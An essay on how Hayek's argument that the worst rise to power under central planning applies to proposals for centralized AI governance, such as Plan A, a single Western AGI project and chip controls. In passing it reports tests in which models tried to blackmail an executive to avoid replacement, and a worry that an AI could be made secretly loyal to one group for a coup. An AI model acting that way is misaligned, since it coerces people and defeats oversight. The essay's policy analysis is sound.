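# Hayek's "Why the Worst Get on Top" as an argument against centralized AI governance

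## What does Hayek argue in "Why the Worst Get on Top"?

"Why the Worst Get on Top" is the tenth chapter of Friedrich Hayek's *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), a polemic against economic planning. Hayek's argument, the selection claim, is that a system that directs a whole society by one plan will tend to bring unscrupulous people to the top, whatever its founders intended. Critics now make the same kind of argument against centralized AI governance, meaning any arrangement that gives one body, or a few acting together, decisive authority over advanced AI or over the chips and data centres that train and run it.

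Hayek argues against the belief that the cruelty of the totalitarian regimes was a "historical accident" that happened because thugs set them up. On this view, the rise of Himmler and Heydrich might be evidence about the German character but not about the system, and decent people could run the same system for everyone's good. Hayek sees nothing dishonourable in approving of "a dictatorship of the good". He grants that a peaceful transition would probably produce better leaders, and that he would rather live under English fascists than under any others, but he denies that the difference would matter much in the end.

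Hayek used "planning" fairly narrowly, to mean the "central direction of all economic activity according to a single plan". A government is not planning in this sense when it sets general rules and lets people make their own plans within them, or when it imposes the same safety rules on every producer. In a later essay in Reason, *"Planning" Our Way to Serfdom*, Hayek traced the idea to organizers of the German war economy in the First World War, and its popularity to the Russian communists. By the 1940s, planning was what Bruce Caldwell, the editor of the book's 2007 edition, called "everyone's favorite remedy for the ills of the world" (quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day*, 2021).

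Economists had by then spent two decades arguing over whether central planning could work. Robert Skidelsky (2006) recounts the exchange in *Hayek versus Keynes*. Ludwig von Mises argued in 1920 that without a market in capital goods, nobody could work out which investments were worth making. Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner answered in 1936–37 that a planning board could announce prices, watch for shortages and surpluses, and adjust until supply met demand. Hayek thought this absurd, because the board could never gather the knowledge it would need. *The Road to Serfdom* added a political objection to the economic one, arguing that planning would destroy liberty even where the planners valued it.

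### The argument in four premises

Hayek does not number his steps, and he makes the case for the opening one in an earlier chapter, on democracy and planning. Put in order, they run as follows:

1. A comprehensive plan needs a large group of people who agree on one ranking of aims.
2. Such a group forms around the lowest common denominator of values, grows by recruiting the docile and gullible, and holds together through hatred of an enemy.
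3. A plan that overrides all other ends requires acts that ordinary morals forbid.
4. Scrupulous people avoid the posts that involve such acts, so readiness to do wrong becomes a path to promotion.

Planning requires agreement because resources are scarce. Steel used for a railway cannot be used for a hospital, so whoever draws up the plan has to decide which matters more, and do the same for everything else. Hayek says that this presupposes "a complete ethical code", which free societies lack because their members have never needed one. People may vote for planning and still disagree about its goals, like travellers, in Hayek's comparison, who commit to a journey together before agreeing on where to go. A parliament cannot settle the disagreement, because every member may prefer some plan to no plan while no particular plan has majority support. Amending a plan clause by clause also ruins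 it, since its parts have to fit together. As the parliament stalls, the public loses patience and is increasingly drawn to anyone who looks strong enough "to get things done". Hayek argues that from then on, the majority's wishes matter less than which single group is large and united enough to impose its ranking on the rest.

Hayek thinks three "negative" principles decide who belongs to that group. First, he supposes that educated people differ more in their views and tastes, so a leader who wants a big block of people with nearly identical values will find it where standards are lower. He adds that this does not mean most people have low standards. Second, because this block is still too small, the leader adds people who have no strong convictions and will accept a ready-made creed if they hear it loudly and often enough. Third, the leader unites them against an enemy, because people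 agree more easily on whom to hate than on any positive task. Hayek's examples are Jews in Germany and kulaks, the better-off peasants, in Soviet Russia. He doubts that collectivism could exist on a world scale except in the service of a small ruling elite.

This is the weakest part of the chapter. Hayek offers little evidence beyond the regimes he is trying to explain, and he hedges, calling the point about education "probably true" and the one about enemies "almost a law of human nature". The reasoning also has a gap, because people with simple tastes need not be cruel, and a crowd of conformists might unite around something harmless. The conclusion that the group will be morally bad therefore depends mostly on its having a common enemy. If a coalition can hold together without one, the premise predicts that its members will be mediocre and obedient, but not that they will be "the worst".

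The claim about forbidden acts does not depend on how the group came together. In what Hayek calls individualist ethics, moral rules hold whatever the purpose. Torturing someone or betraying a confidence is wrong even if no harm follows in the particular case. He likens such rules to the Rule of Law, which for him means that government follows general rules announced in advance instead of issuing orders case by case. A plan with one overriding end cannot accept such rules, since any fixed rule may at some point obstruct that end. Shooting hostages, killing the old or sick and uprooting hundreds of thousands of people then become matters of expediency. This follows only if the purpose overrides everything else. Hayek remarks that even the war had led Britain to set aside very few of its other values, so on his own account an urgent common purpose is not enough.

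Somebody must then carry out the acts, in places such as the Gestapo, the administration of a concentration camp and the Ministry of Propaganda, which are Hayek's examples. A person of ordinary morals would find the work distasteful and somewhat dangerous, with no outlet for idealism. These jobs satisfy only a taste for power. The regime still needs people who will do them expertly, so "the readiness to do bad things becomes a path to promotion and power".

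Hayek ends his argument with a comparison from the American economist Frank Knight, published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 1938. Knight argued that the authorities of a collectivist state would have to do such things whether they wanted to or not. He thought people who disliked wielding power were about as likely to end up in charge as a very tender-hearted person was to get "the job of whipping-master in a slave plantation". The comparison is a good one because anyone who keeps that job has to use the whip. A kind candidate would probably not apply, and would not last long if appointed, so more careful hiring would not solve the problem.

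### Followers, officials and the leader

"The worst" covers people at three levels of such a system, and Hayek does not mean the same thing by it at each.

The negative principles select the followers. These people lack independence, but Hayek says it would be "highly unjust" to suppose that they lack moral fervour. He compares the feeling behind National Socialism and communism to that behind the great religious movements, and believes that many ordinary supporters approve of terrible deeds out of unselfish devotion.

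Hayek's argument about officials rests on the premises about forbidden acts and promotion. The officials he describes are bad in the ordinary sense. They must be "completely unprincipled and literally capable of everything", loyal to the leader personally and free of any ideals that might interfere with the leader's intentions. This is the closest Hayek comes to describing a mechanism that one could look for elsewhere, since one can examine what any organization requires of its staff and whom it promotes.

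His case about the supreme leader is thinner, and it draws on all four premises. The founder of such a regime is whoever unites the group behind it, which favours a skilful demagogue. Ruthlessness also helps at this stage. Hayek observes that the socialist parties in Germany and Italy declined to take over government before fascism triumphed, because their democratic ideals kept them from using the methods their programme needed. Once in office, the dictator "would soon have to choose between disregard of ordinary morals and failure". A successor who has risen through the unpleasant posts has already passed the test that officials face. Hayek admits at the end that he has not fully covered how leaders emerge. His premises allow for a decent person to head the system at first, but they imply that this person will fail, leave or change in character, and the last of these is a different process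 from selection.

### Why concentration creates power

Hayek's opponents answered his warnings about planners by arguing that planning merely moves existing economic power from private owners to the public. In his 1938 introduction to a book on the economics of socialism, the political theorist B. E. Lippincott wrote that a central planning board would have power "no greater than the power collectively exercised by private boards of directors".

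Hayek calls this a play upon words. Each of a thousand competing firms can refuse to hire a particular man, but none can stop the others from hiring him, and unless the firms conspire, nobody can use their combined power. If they are put under one board, the board can. Hayek concludes that uniting dispersed powers creates an amount of power "infinitely greater than any that existed before", and that dividing power reduces the total. A footnote explains that he means power that people consciously wield over other people, not "power" in the sense of whatever causes events to happen, the quantity of which never changes.

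Hayek therefore contrasts economic and political power. He admits that private economic power can coerce, but says it is "never power over the whole life of a person". When the state centralizes economic power as an instrument of political power, he argues, it creates a dependence "scarcely distinguishable from slavery".

Hayek's "infinitely" is rhetoric, but the underlying point is sound where people would otherwise have alternatives, and it weakens as those alternatives dwindle. Hayek knew this, and earlier in the book he describes an economy of independent private monopolies, each planning its own industry, as in many respects even worse than full central direction. In his account, competition protects people, and private ownership protects them much less without it.

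A board would hold this newly created power whether its members were good or bad, so the claim does not by itself explain who rises. But it adds to the selection claim, because greater power is more attractive to people with a taste for it and lets them do more damage.

### Selection, corruption and knowledge

Hayek opens the chapter with a line from the Victorian historian Lord Acton: "Power tends to corrupt, and absolute power corrupts absolutely." It is an odd motto, because Acton claims that holding power makes people worse, while Hayek's argument is about which people get power. An example of corruption is a minister who enters office honest and starts taking bribes after ten years in which nobody could dismiss him. Selection doesn't require anyone's character to change, as when one official resigns rather than sign a deportation order and the colleague who signs it is put in charge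 of the department. To tell the two apart, an investigator would have to know what the people at the top were like before they got there.

The knowledge problem is Hayek's separate argument that no central body can gather the dispersed knowledge it would need to plan an economy. Even an honest and able planner could set the price of steel too low, because she has no way of learning which of several thousand workshops could have used timber instead.

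Either argument could fail without the other failing. Even if Lange and Lerner were right that a board could find workable prices by trial and error, its members would still have to rank hospitals against railways for people who disagree, and would still need staff willing to enforce the ranking. This affects how much of Hayek's case would survive better information. Skidelsky (2020), in *Keynes v Hayek*, cites a passage from 1960 in which Hayek wrote that if men were omniscient "there would be little case for liberty", and objects that such a defence of liberty depends on the planner's ignorance. The objection mostly doesn't apply to the selection claim. It applies in part because one of Hayek's reasons for denying that a complete ranking of aims exists is that no mind can survey more than a small part of human needs. But his other reason, that people's values conflict, would remain however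 much the planner knew.

### Keynes's reply

John Maynard Keynes read the book while crossing the Atlantic to the Bretton Woods conference and wrote to Hayek on 28 June 1944. He called it "a grand book" and said he was in "deeply moved agreement" with its moral and philosophical position, but he drew nearly the opposite conclusion about policy. He wrote that planning should take place in a community where as many people as possible, "both leaders and followers", share Hayek's moral position. "Moderate planning will be safe", he wrote, if the planners are "rightly orientated in their own minds and hearts to the moral issue". Backhouse and Bateman quote this passage from the standard edition of Keynes's writings in *Keynes Praising Hayek*. An online transcript, *Keynes's letter to Hayek in 1944* (2013), includes his concession that an important section of those who wanted planning held moral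 ideas exactly opposite to Hayek's.

This can look like the belief that Hayek's chapter attacks. A 2014 Econlib article interprets it that way, claiming that for Keynes the problem was making sure the best people were in charge, and that government could then be unlimited. Daniel Kuehn, a reader, objected in a comment below the article that Keynes had said neither thing. The letter supports Kuehn's objection, since Keynes wrote about the morals of a whole community and about moderate planning.

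Hayek's premises do provide an answer to someone who proposes a comprehensive plan run by good people. However good the planners' intentions were at the start, their duties would conflict with their moral views, so they would have to act against those views or give way to people who lacked them.

Keynes's actual proposal is harder for Hayek to answer. A moderate plan does not override all other ends, so it does not follow from the premises that it must require forbidden acts, and without such acts scrupulous people have no special reason to stay away. Keynes also needs people to agree only on the moral limits of what government may do, not on a complete ranking of aims, and Hayek himself holds that majorities can truly agree on general rules.

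For his argument to apply to moderate planning, Hayek has to argue that moderate planning does not stay moderate. He says that planning and competition combine badly, and that once the state controls a large enough share of resources, it indirectly controls almost everything. He cites an official estimate that German public authorities directly controlled the use of 53 per cent of the national income in 1928. Keynes objected that Hayek admitted a line had to be drawn somewhere and gave no guidance about where, yet tried to persuade his readers that a single step towards planning would lead them over the precipice. Skidelsky finds the criticism cogent, but notes in Hayek's defence that he was warning about where planning tends to lead, and that the survival of democratic socialism does not refute this warning.

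Skidelsky is less persuaded by Keynes's trust in a community that "thinks and feels rightly". He agrees that it was safer to have Churchill running a war economy than Hitler, although the two countries organized theirs in similar ways. But he calls the argument static, because a society that lives for long with dangerous acts by its government forgets why they are dangerous. His example is the level of state surveillance that people now accept because they trust those who carry it out. This is a serious reply to Keynes, but it concerns the corruption of a whole community and does not show that moderate planning promotes unscrupulous people.

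## How has the argument been used against centralized AI governance?

Explicit citations of "Why the Worst Get on Top" seem rare in writing about AI. Most critics who name Hayek use the knowledge problem. Others make his claim about who rises to power without naming him. Several appear to make this claim but have a different concern, usually the loss of rivals who could stop a bad leader.

R Street's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* is among the sources that come closest to citing Hayek's chapter. The commentary, from a free-market think tank in Washington, responds to Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants the government to own half of each large AI company, and to reports that Trump administration officials had discussed acquiring shares in firms such as OpenAI and Anthropic. It cites *The Road to Serfdom* as a whole for its warning that planning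 leads to repression and stagnation, but it does not mention chapter 10, "Why the Worst Get on Top", or discuss who would rise to run a nationalized industry.

R Street describes a selection effect among firms. Once officials decide which companies deserve support, companies gain more from pleasing officials than from improving their products. R Street's evidence comes from older industries. The economist Alfred Kahn, whom President Carter brought in to reform the Civil Aeronautics Board, found the airlines' hold on it so strong that he concluded the agency had to be abolished. This is better evidence than most of the critics offer, but it supports a different claim from Hayek's, because a company can be good at courting regulators without having unscrupulous leaders.

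### A global authority

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. He supposes that if people keep drawing, someone will eventually pull out a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. He argues that a general defence against such technologies would require constant surveillance of everyone and global governance strong enough to stop any state from opting out.

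Max Borders, in *The Paradox of Turnkey Totalitarianism*, replies that Bostrom forgets what kind of people would run the system. Borders writes about engineered diseases and mentions neither AI nor Hayek, but he makes the selection claim that "politics selects for arrogance and sociopathy". He argues that a wise leader may hold such power for a time but will have to pass it on, and that "there is always a sociopath waiting".

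Borders's evidence does not support this. His main example is the possibility that US-funded research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology caused the Covid-19 pandemic. He thinks the most likely explanation is an accident, which would be a reason to doubt regulators' competence but would not suggest that they are sociopaths. He also correctly points out that states have killed far more people than individuals or companies have, but this does not show that states promote sociopaths. And if all politics selects for sociopathy, the national governments that a world authority would supervise have the same defect. Hayek at least gave a reason to expect comprehensive planning to be worse in this respect than ordinary government.

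Borders makes a stronger argument about succession. A surveillance system outlives the people who build it, and even a fair process for choosing leaders will eventually select a bad one. This argument holds even if the worst people don't tend to rise to power, as long as one bad leader could do lasting damage.

The economist Bryan Caplan worried about this kind of lasting damage a decade before Bostrom's paper. In "The Totalitarian Threat" (2008), he observed that the Soviet and Chinese regimes softened after Stalin and Mao died, and that freer countries abroad had helped undermine totalitarian rule. A world government would have no freer countries to compete with, and new technology might help its rulers watch their subjects and put off the problem of succession. Caplan's main concern is how long a tyranny would last once it existed. His history also fits badly with Borders's account, because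 Stalin and Mao were succeeded by milder rulers.

Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes on economics and technology, argues that Bostrom's global government would probably increase existential risk, the risk of human extinction or permanent collapse. He reasons that most dangerous technologies have antidotes. Strict surveillance of laboratories might prevent an engineered plague, but so might cheap vaccines and better protective equipment. A government that steers research everywhere will sometimes hold back an antidote by mistake, and no one will be outside its reach and free to develop it. Because this argument rests on error, it would apply even to a government run by good people.

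Tabarrok's *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (2024) discusses AI and the incentives of governments. In the comments below the essay, he argues that firms take better account of long-term costs than politicians do. A farmer about to retire still has a reason to look after the soil because exhausted land sells for less, while a politician at the end of a term has no such asset to sell. Again, the problem comes from the position rather than the person holding it. One commenter found it odd to conclude that existential risk should be left to firms, which care about the next quarter's profit. Tabarrok agreed that firms' incentives are also badly misaligned, but said the question was whether governments could be relied on to improve them.

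Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, replied that supporters of regulation know how often it misfires, but think worlds without it are "even more doomed". Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, disagreed. He thought the rules needed to satisfy the most worried people had a significant chance of causing catastrophe themselves, through totalitarianism or because governments would be worse than companies at making AI safe. Much of this disagreement is about how dangerous unregulated AI would be. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 80 per cent has much more reason to accept a considerable risk of bad rulers to reduce it than someone who puts it at 10 per cent.

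Adam Thierer's *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023), a study for R Street, appeared when Sam Altman of OpenAI was suggesting that the world probably needed a global regulator. Thierer calls the idea "both unwise and unlikely to work". He thinks it is unlikely to work because many countries would refuse to give up capabilities that their adversaries were developing, and unwise because it might restrict liberties, create hostility between nations or deprive people of technologies that reduce other risks. He would rely instead on constant communication between governments, informal norms, and American capabilities that match those of any adversary. Thierer also mocks grand schemes run by "enlightened global bureaucracies", but doubting that officials would be enlightened is a much weaker position than Hayek's view that the worst people tend to rise to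 the top.

### Control of compute

A government could also control AI by deciding who may train or use the most powerful models. Jeremy Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, attacks a white paper that proposed standards and licensing for such models. Many of the white paper's authors had connections to OpenAI or Google.

Howard argues that nobody can make a general-purpose model incapable of harm, just as nobody can make a computer that can't be used for blackmail. So the only way to prevent misuse is to keep the full model from the public and offer a restricted service instead. If AI becomes very powerful, the few people with full access will have an enormous advantage over everyone else. Some of those left out will steal a model or pay to train their own. Others who "crave power and wealth" will seek senior posts at the companies that have the models, or in the government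 departments that decide who gets them. Howard expects that people who are "experts at chasing profits" will end up running organizations that started out with good intentions. He also expects that a licensing board could become the most powerful group in the world.

This comes close to the selection claim, although Howard does not attribute it to Hayek. Howard explains why ambitious people would apply for these posts, which is only half of Hayek's mechanism. He gives no reason for scrupulous people to stay away or for those who make the appointments to prefer the wrong candidates. His warning is also most convincing if controls on compute work, yet he argues that they cannot be enforced because people around the world could pool their gaming computers and train a model together. If he is right, the posts are worth less to anyone who craves power.

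The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Misalignment by design* applies the same suspicion to people already in politics. The institute, which opposes most regulation, argues that politicians who threaten to stop data centres really want to control them, and that an independent AI infrastructure is "the last thing any power seeker wants". *Misalignment by design* does not mention Hayek and offers no evidence about the politicians' motives.

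Supporters of compute governance concede some of the danger. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim, Haydn Belfield and colleagues explain that compute is convenient to regulate because chips are easier to detect, count and withhold than data or algorithms, and only a few companies make the most advanced ones. But they also warn that careless or badly scoped policies carry significant risks, including the centralization of power. This risk follows from their own case, because whatever lets a regulator keep chips from a terrorist would also let it keep them from a political opponent. They concede this without addressing whether the regulator is likely to be the sort of person who would do that. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's July 2026 proposal for a US–China agreement to slow AI development and track AI chips, has raised a similar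 fear. The writer Ramez Naam, whom Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, called it "a recipe for authoritarianism".

### A single project

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research group Forethought, makes the most careful argument in this debate, though it never mentions Hayek. It considers whether Western countries should merge their work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work. Forethought's best guess is that a single project would be "probably net bad" because of the risks from concentrated power, but the group stresses that it could easily be wrong.

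Forethought argues that a merger would concentrate power. The merged project would have more resources than any separate project would have had, and fewer outsiders would have both the expertise and the motive to expose its misconduct. It would not need to sell its best systems to keep up with competitors, so the rest of the world would have less access to advanced AI. It would also probably work more closely with the US government. If there were several projects, some would remain more independent of the state because the government's attention is limited.

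The fear is that centralization would make the future less pluralist and a coup more likely, possibly leading to a permanent dictatorship. A coup could rely on an AI system secretly loyal to one person or group, and that loyalty would be easier to build in if few independent experts could examine the system. Forethought accepts that a single project could have checks and balances, and could let many companies adapt its models and sell access to them. But these would be policies, which the project could abandon more easily than a company can ignore its competitors.

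Forethought also finds the benefits of merging doubtful. Western companies would race each other less, but regulation could achieve much of that without a merger, and China might respond to a merger by speeding up. A single project would probably be harder to steal from, but it would also be a more tempting target. Forethought puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 per cent, lower than many others do, and says a higher figure might change the balance. It also thinks the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects.

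Forethought's argument depends very little on who would be in charge. It would still work if the head of the single project came from the same pool of people who would otherwise run the competing companies, and was no more likely to be unscrupulous than any of them. An unscrupulous head of one company among several faces rivals with comparable systems, while the head of a single project does not. Having several projects does make it more likely that at least one has a bad leader, so the argument depends on the others being able to contain that leader. Character matters only when Forethought asks what would stop a very powerful project from ignoring its checks and balances. That question is urgent only if somebody in the project would want to ignore them. Hayek's selection claim would give a reason to expect that somebody would, but Forethought relies only on the possibility.

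Its reasoning is much closer to Hayek's reply to Lippincott about uniting dispersed powers. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper against racing China to superintelligence, makes a related point about the United States. People who want to win the race assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage over other states. If so, the few Americans who controlled it would have the same advantage over other Americans, and a successful coup would become far more likely.

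*All Watched Over* (2026), a blog essay prompted by a discussion with Sam Altman, argues that the United States has done well because of its checks and balances, not because its presidents "have all been saints or geniuses". It therefore calls for building and deploying AI in ways that spread power from the start, and expresses doubt that centralized means can lead to a decentralized future. On this view, relying on leaders' character is a mistake whether or not the worst tend to rise.

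### Hayek's other argument

Critics who name Hayek usually cite the knowledge problem. The Daily Economy's *The Nationalization of AI Threatens Innovation and the American Mind* makes the familiar argument that no panel of officials could match the intelligence spread across a free society.

Gregory Robson and Justin Tosi, in *AI and Political Economy*, use the argument against the idea that AI itself could plan an economy. The planning system would have to track everyone's changing wants and predict other AI systems, which are becoming economic actors and would be trying to predict it. Robson and Tosi add that even a capable AI planner might favour its own interests, and cite tests in which models tried to blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. This worry is about the planner's character, but it is based on the machine's behaviour rather than on how anyone was promoted.

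Robson and Tosi were answering a question the economist Daron Acemoglu had raised. Writing in Project Syndicate in 2023, Acemoglu considers whether AI could make central planning more efficient than markets, and mostly sides with Hayek. His reasons are that much of the knowledge Hayek cared about "by its nature cannot enter into statistics", and that markets create information as well as process it. But Acemoglu also argues that, even if AI could do everything a market does, concentrating power in a central authority would be a major concern. His example is the famine that killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s. Acemoglu writes that Stalin had enough information and used it to take as much grain as possible, so the famine was not the result of a miscalculation.

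The example clearly separates the problem of power from the problem of knowledge, since better data would only have helped Stalin find more grain. It does not illustrate the selection claim, because Acemoglu does not ask how such a man came to be in charge. He applies the same concern to Google and Microsoft, and concludes that keeping AI decentralized may require more regulation. *The fatal conceit of regulating artificial intelligence* (2025) draws on Hayek to attack another of Acemoglu's essays for proposing more regulation, so both sides of the argument about regulation now use Hayek.

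If AI could gather the knowledge that so far only people on the spot have had, the knowledge problem would become less serious. But Hayek's claim that the worst get on top would, if anything, matter more, because a planner who knew enough to run an economy well would have more power than any planner Hayek had in mind.

### The common form of the argument

No single critic sets out the whole selection argument as it applies to AI. Put together from the versions above, it has four premises:

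1. Whoever controls advanced AI or its compute will have far more power over other people than anyone has now. *(Argued, on the assumption that AI becomes powerful enough.)*
2. That power will attract people who want it for its own sake. *(Asserted without evidence, by Howard and the Competitive Enterprise Institute.)*
3. Such people will be more likely than others to get the top posts and keep them. *(Asserted without adequate evidence, by Borders.)*
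4. Once they are there, nobody outside will be able to restrain or remove them. *(Argued by Forethought, but dependent on how people design the institution.)*

The premises about power and restraint make a case against centralization even if the other two are false. To support the selection claim, the critics need to show that the wrong people would get the posts, and they offer the least support for this. They have mostly dropped Hayek's own explanation, that scrupulous people avoid posts that require acts they consider wrong, and rely instead on the attraction of power. But a powerful post also attracts people who think the work is important, and many people would apply to run an AI authority because they feared what AI might do without one.

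## Do the proposed AI institutions meet Hayek's conditions?

Hayek accepted some regulations and some international authorities. In chapter 3 of *The Road to Serfdom*, he writes that a government may ban poisonous substances, limit working hours or impose sanitary rules without damaging competition, and that the only question is whether the benefit exceeds the cost. He sets two conditions: the restriction must affect all potential producers equally, and the government must not use it to control prices or quantities indirectly. He also accepts direct regulation where a business causes harm that its owner cannot be charged for, such as factory smoke. An AI developer whose product endangers outsiders seems to be a similar case.

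In chapter 6, Hayek compares general rules to the Highway Code, which governs how people drive but not where they go. He accepts building regulations and factory laws if the government means them to be permanent and does not use them to favour or harm particular people. He rejects a law that lets a board do as it pleases, even if a parliament passed it, because nobody can predict what the board will do. Hayek noticed that words such as "fair" and "reasonable" in a statute leave decisions to officials. The word "safe" could easily do the same in an AI law.

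In Chapter 15, on international order, Hayek rejects economic planning across nations, which he thinks could only be "a naked rule of force", but he wants an authority that can stop states from harming their neighbours. Its powers would be "mainly of a negative kind", and strict rules would bind it. A supporter of an AI treaty could fairly quote this, but an opponent could quote the same chapter's warning about exclusive control of a single essential commodity, which compute could become. Hayek argues that whoever controlled the world's petrol or rubber could decide which countries may start new industries, and could defend almost any decision by citing technical necessities that no outsider could effectively question.

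Together with Hayek's account of who rises to power, these passages suggest four questions about any body that would govern AI:

1. Does it direct a society's ends, or limit one activity?
2. Does it act by general rules or by discretion?
3. Must its staff do things that scrupulous people refuse to do?
4. Can outsiders remove its leaders?

The question about staff tests the selection claim most directly. The questions about ends and rules matter because Hayek expects a body with one overriding purpose and no fixed rules to demand wrongful acts. The power to remove leaders limits how long bad ones stay, though it may not stop them from rising.

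### Registering and inspecting chips

Under Plan A, chip factories, data centres and the companies that buy AI chips would register with the government and admit inspectors. Buyers would need permission to resell chips. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of Plan A's text, defends these rules in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* by comparing them to American controls on medicines such as Xanax. Manufacturers and pharmacies that handle these medicines also have to register, accept inspections and guard their stock. Those controls annoy doctors and patients and sometimes cause shortages, but they have not produced a police state. Alexander guesses that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the 50th percentile of American industries to the 95th in how annoying its regulations are.

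The comparison is very close to Hayek's own example of poisons, and it seems right for registration and inspection. The rules cover one industry and treat every factory alike. Inspectors would check records and count machines, which a scrupulous person could do for a whole career. In the United States, they would work for an agency that answers to the courts and an elected government.

The comparison with a medicines regulator is weaker for the rest of the system. A regulator cannot remotely disable pills that a pharmacy has already bought, but Plan A's chips would eventually carry software that lets either the United States or China stop them. Enforcement can also be much harsher than the rule itself. Alexander himself observes that the ban on cocaine led to no-knock raids and stop-and-frisk searches. He expects nothing similar for chips, because there are few factories, large companies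 own them, and ordinary phones and laptops do not contain the regulated chips.

That depends on how small a group of chips the rules cover. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt progress towards superintelligence, has proposed a treaty with a much lower limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, would forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, which a small company or a university department could afford, so inspectors would have many more places to check.

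### Plan A's consortium

The AI Futures Project presents Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction. The plan would delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (9 July 2026). As Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the United States and China would locate about 98.5 per cent of existing AI chips, move them into data centres that both sides can audit, and together raise a shared limit on AI capabilities. Private companies would continue to train and sell models below the limit. In the mid-2030s the two governments would hold the limit at roughly the level of the best human experts while researchers worked out how to make stronger systems safe.

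Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, objected that a "cadre of elites" would decide which research to permit, and compared this to central planning. The AI Futures Project denies this in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, saying that regulators would ban only the most dangerous research, the public could inspect the regulators' evidence, and companies would decide the rest. To limit quantities, the project favours cap-and-trade, in which firms buy and sell a fixed number of permits.

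The AI Futures Project is right that a cap on AI is not central planning by Hayek's definition, since nobody would have to rank hospitals against railways. But it is still a control on quantity, which Hayek did not count among harmless safety rules. The cap would also eventually come close to limiting the whole economy, because in the scenario AI comes to do most of the economy's work and governments confine AI-driven growth to special zones that all parties monitor.

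Plan A relies heavily on discretion. In its account of 2031, a Chinese company gets promising results on AI that keeps learning after its release. Chinese regulators approve, but American regulators want a ban. The president calls Xi Jinping, they "bargain and threaten", and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that treaties are supposed to narrow this kind of bargaining, and that Plan A explains how each country could cripple the other's compute but gives no procedure for deciding what to prohibit. One of Plan A's authors replied that they would welcome a better design, and that even muddling through case by case would improve on the present situation. Perhaps it would, but deciding case by case is what Hayek meant by arbitrary power, because the company could not have known in advance whether its research would be allowed.

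MIRI's treaty is harsher than Plan A but closer to the Rule of Law. Scher and colleagues would prohibit any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps). Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. A developer can therefore tell in advance which rules apply to a run. But the treaty would also ban some research on algorithms, where the line is much harder to draw, and the parties could change the thresholds later. A council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement. Scher and colleagues admit that it "creates some pathways for authoritarian risk", although they think the current course carries more.

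A national law that slowed AI development would be a general rule if it set a published limit on how fast every developer's capabilities may grow, but not if it let regulators set a different pace for each company.

Most of the consortium's staff would be auditors, whose work need not trouble anyone's conscience. Surveillance is the exception. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that governments could read what passes through the monitored data centres, which in this scenario includes most of what people and businesses do. Plan A would have some consumer services keep no record of conversations, but according to the essay, little in the plan would make governments honour this. The AI Futures Project answers that the US government can already look inside American data centres, and that Plan A would let the public and other countries see what it sees. Hayek lists spying among the jobs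 through which people rise in a totalitarian state, so it matters a great deal whether inspectors check only how companies use their chips or also read what users write.

Outsiders would have little power to remove the people in charge. American voters can replace a president, but Chinese citizens cannot vote Xi out, and Alexander describes the other member countries as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". Hayek predicted that great powers would use "international" authorities to impose their will on smaller nations.

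A government that shut down its rival's chips would expect to lose its own, which is a partial safeguard. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks this arrangement is much better than a switch whose owners can cut off their opponents and exempt themselves. Hayek's reasoning supports Buterin, because Hayek thought that having no exceptions to a rule mattered more than what the rule was.

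A larger difficulty is that Plan A assumes good leadership. Alexander says openly that America makes only good choices in the scenario, while other countries behave as one would expect. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* sees little reason to expect wise decisions from a body whose decisions follow bargaining power. It adds that Plan A treats the incentives of competing companies as untrustworthy without showing that an intergovernmental body would have better ones. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, similarly objects that a scenario meant to test a policy cannot assume the political change the policy depends on. By assuming wise leaders, Plan A leaves out Hayek's question of who would rise to power, though these critics do not claim that it would be the worst people.

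Plan A would ban new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In exchange, companies would have to publish their research so that rivals in several countries could catch up. Alexander also fears that a less idealistic government might adopt the ban and drop the publishing requirement. A commenter on the critical essay argued more generally that any plan that spreads power has a close variant that keeps power with the people carrying it out, who have every reason to prefer that variant. The Plan A author who replied to the essay pointed out that rival plans have the same weakness. This is a fair defence of Plan A against its rivals, but it doesn't stop a government from adopting the ban without the publishing requirement.

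### A single state project

The case for a single state-led project rests largely on security. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND report's finding that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing their models. It also cites a US commission's 2024 call for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.

Such a project would not plan the economy, but it would have one urgent aim, and its managers would give orders, as in any laboratory. The content of those orders matters most. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) argues that a key objective must be to develop AI-powered "denial capabilities" that would let the United States stabilize the strategic environment. The public version blacks out the details, so an outsider cannot judge whether a scrupulous engineer would refuse to build these capabilities.

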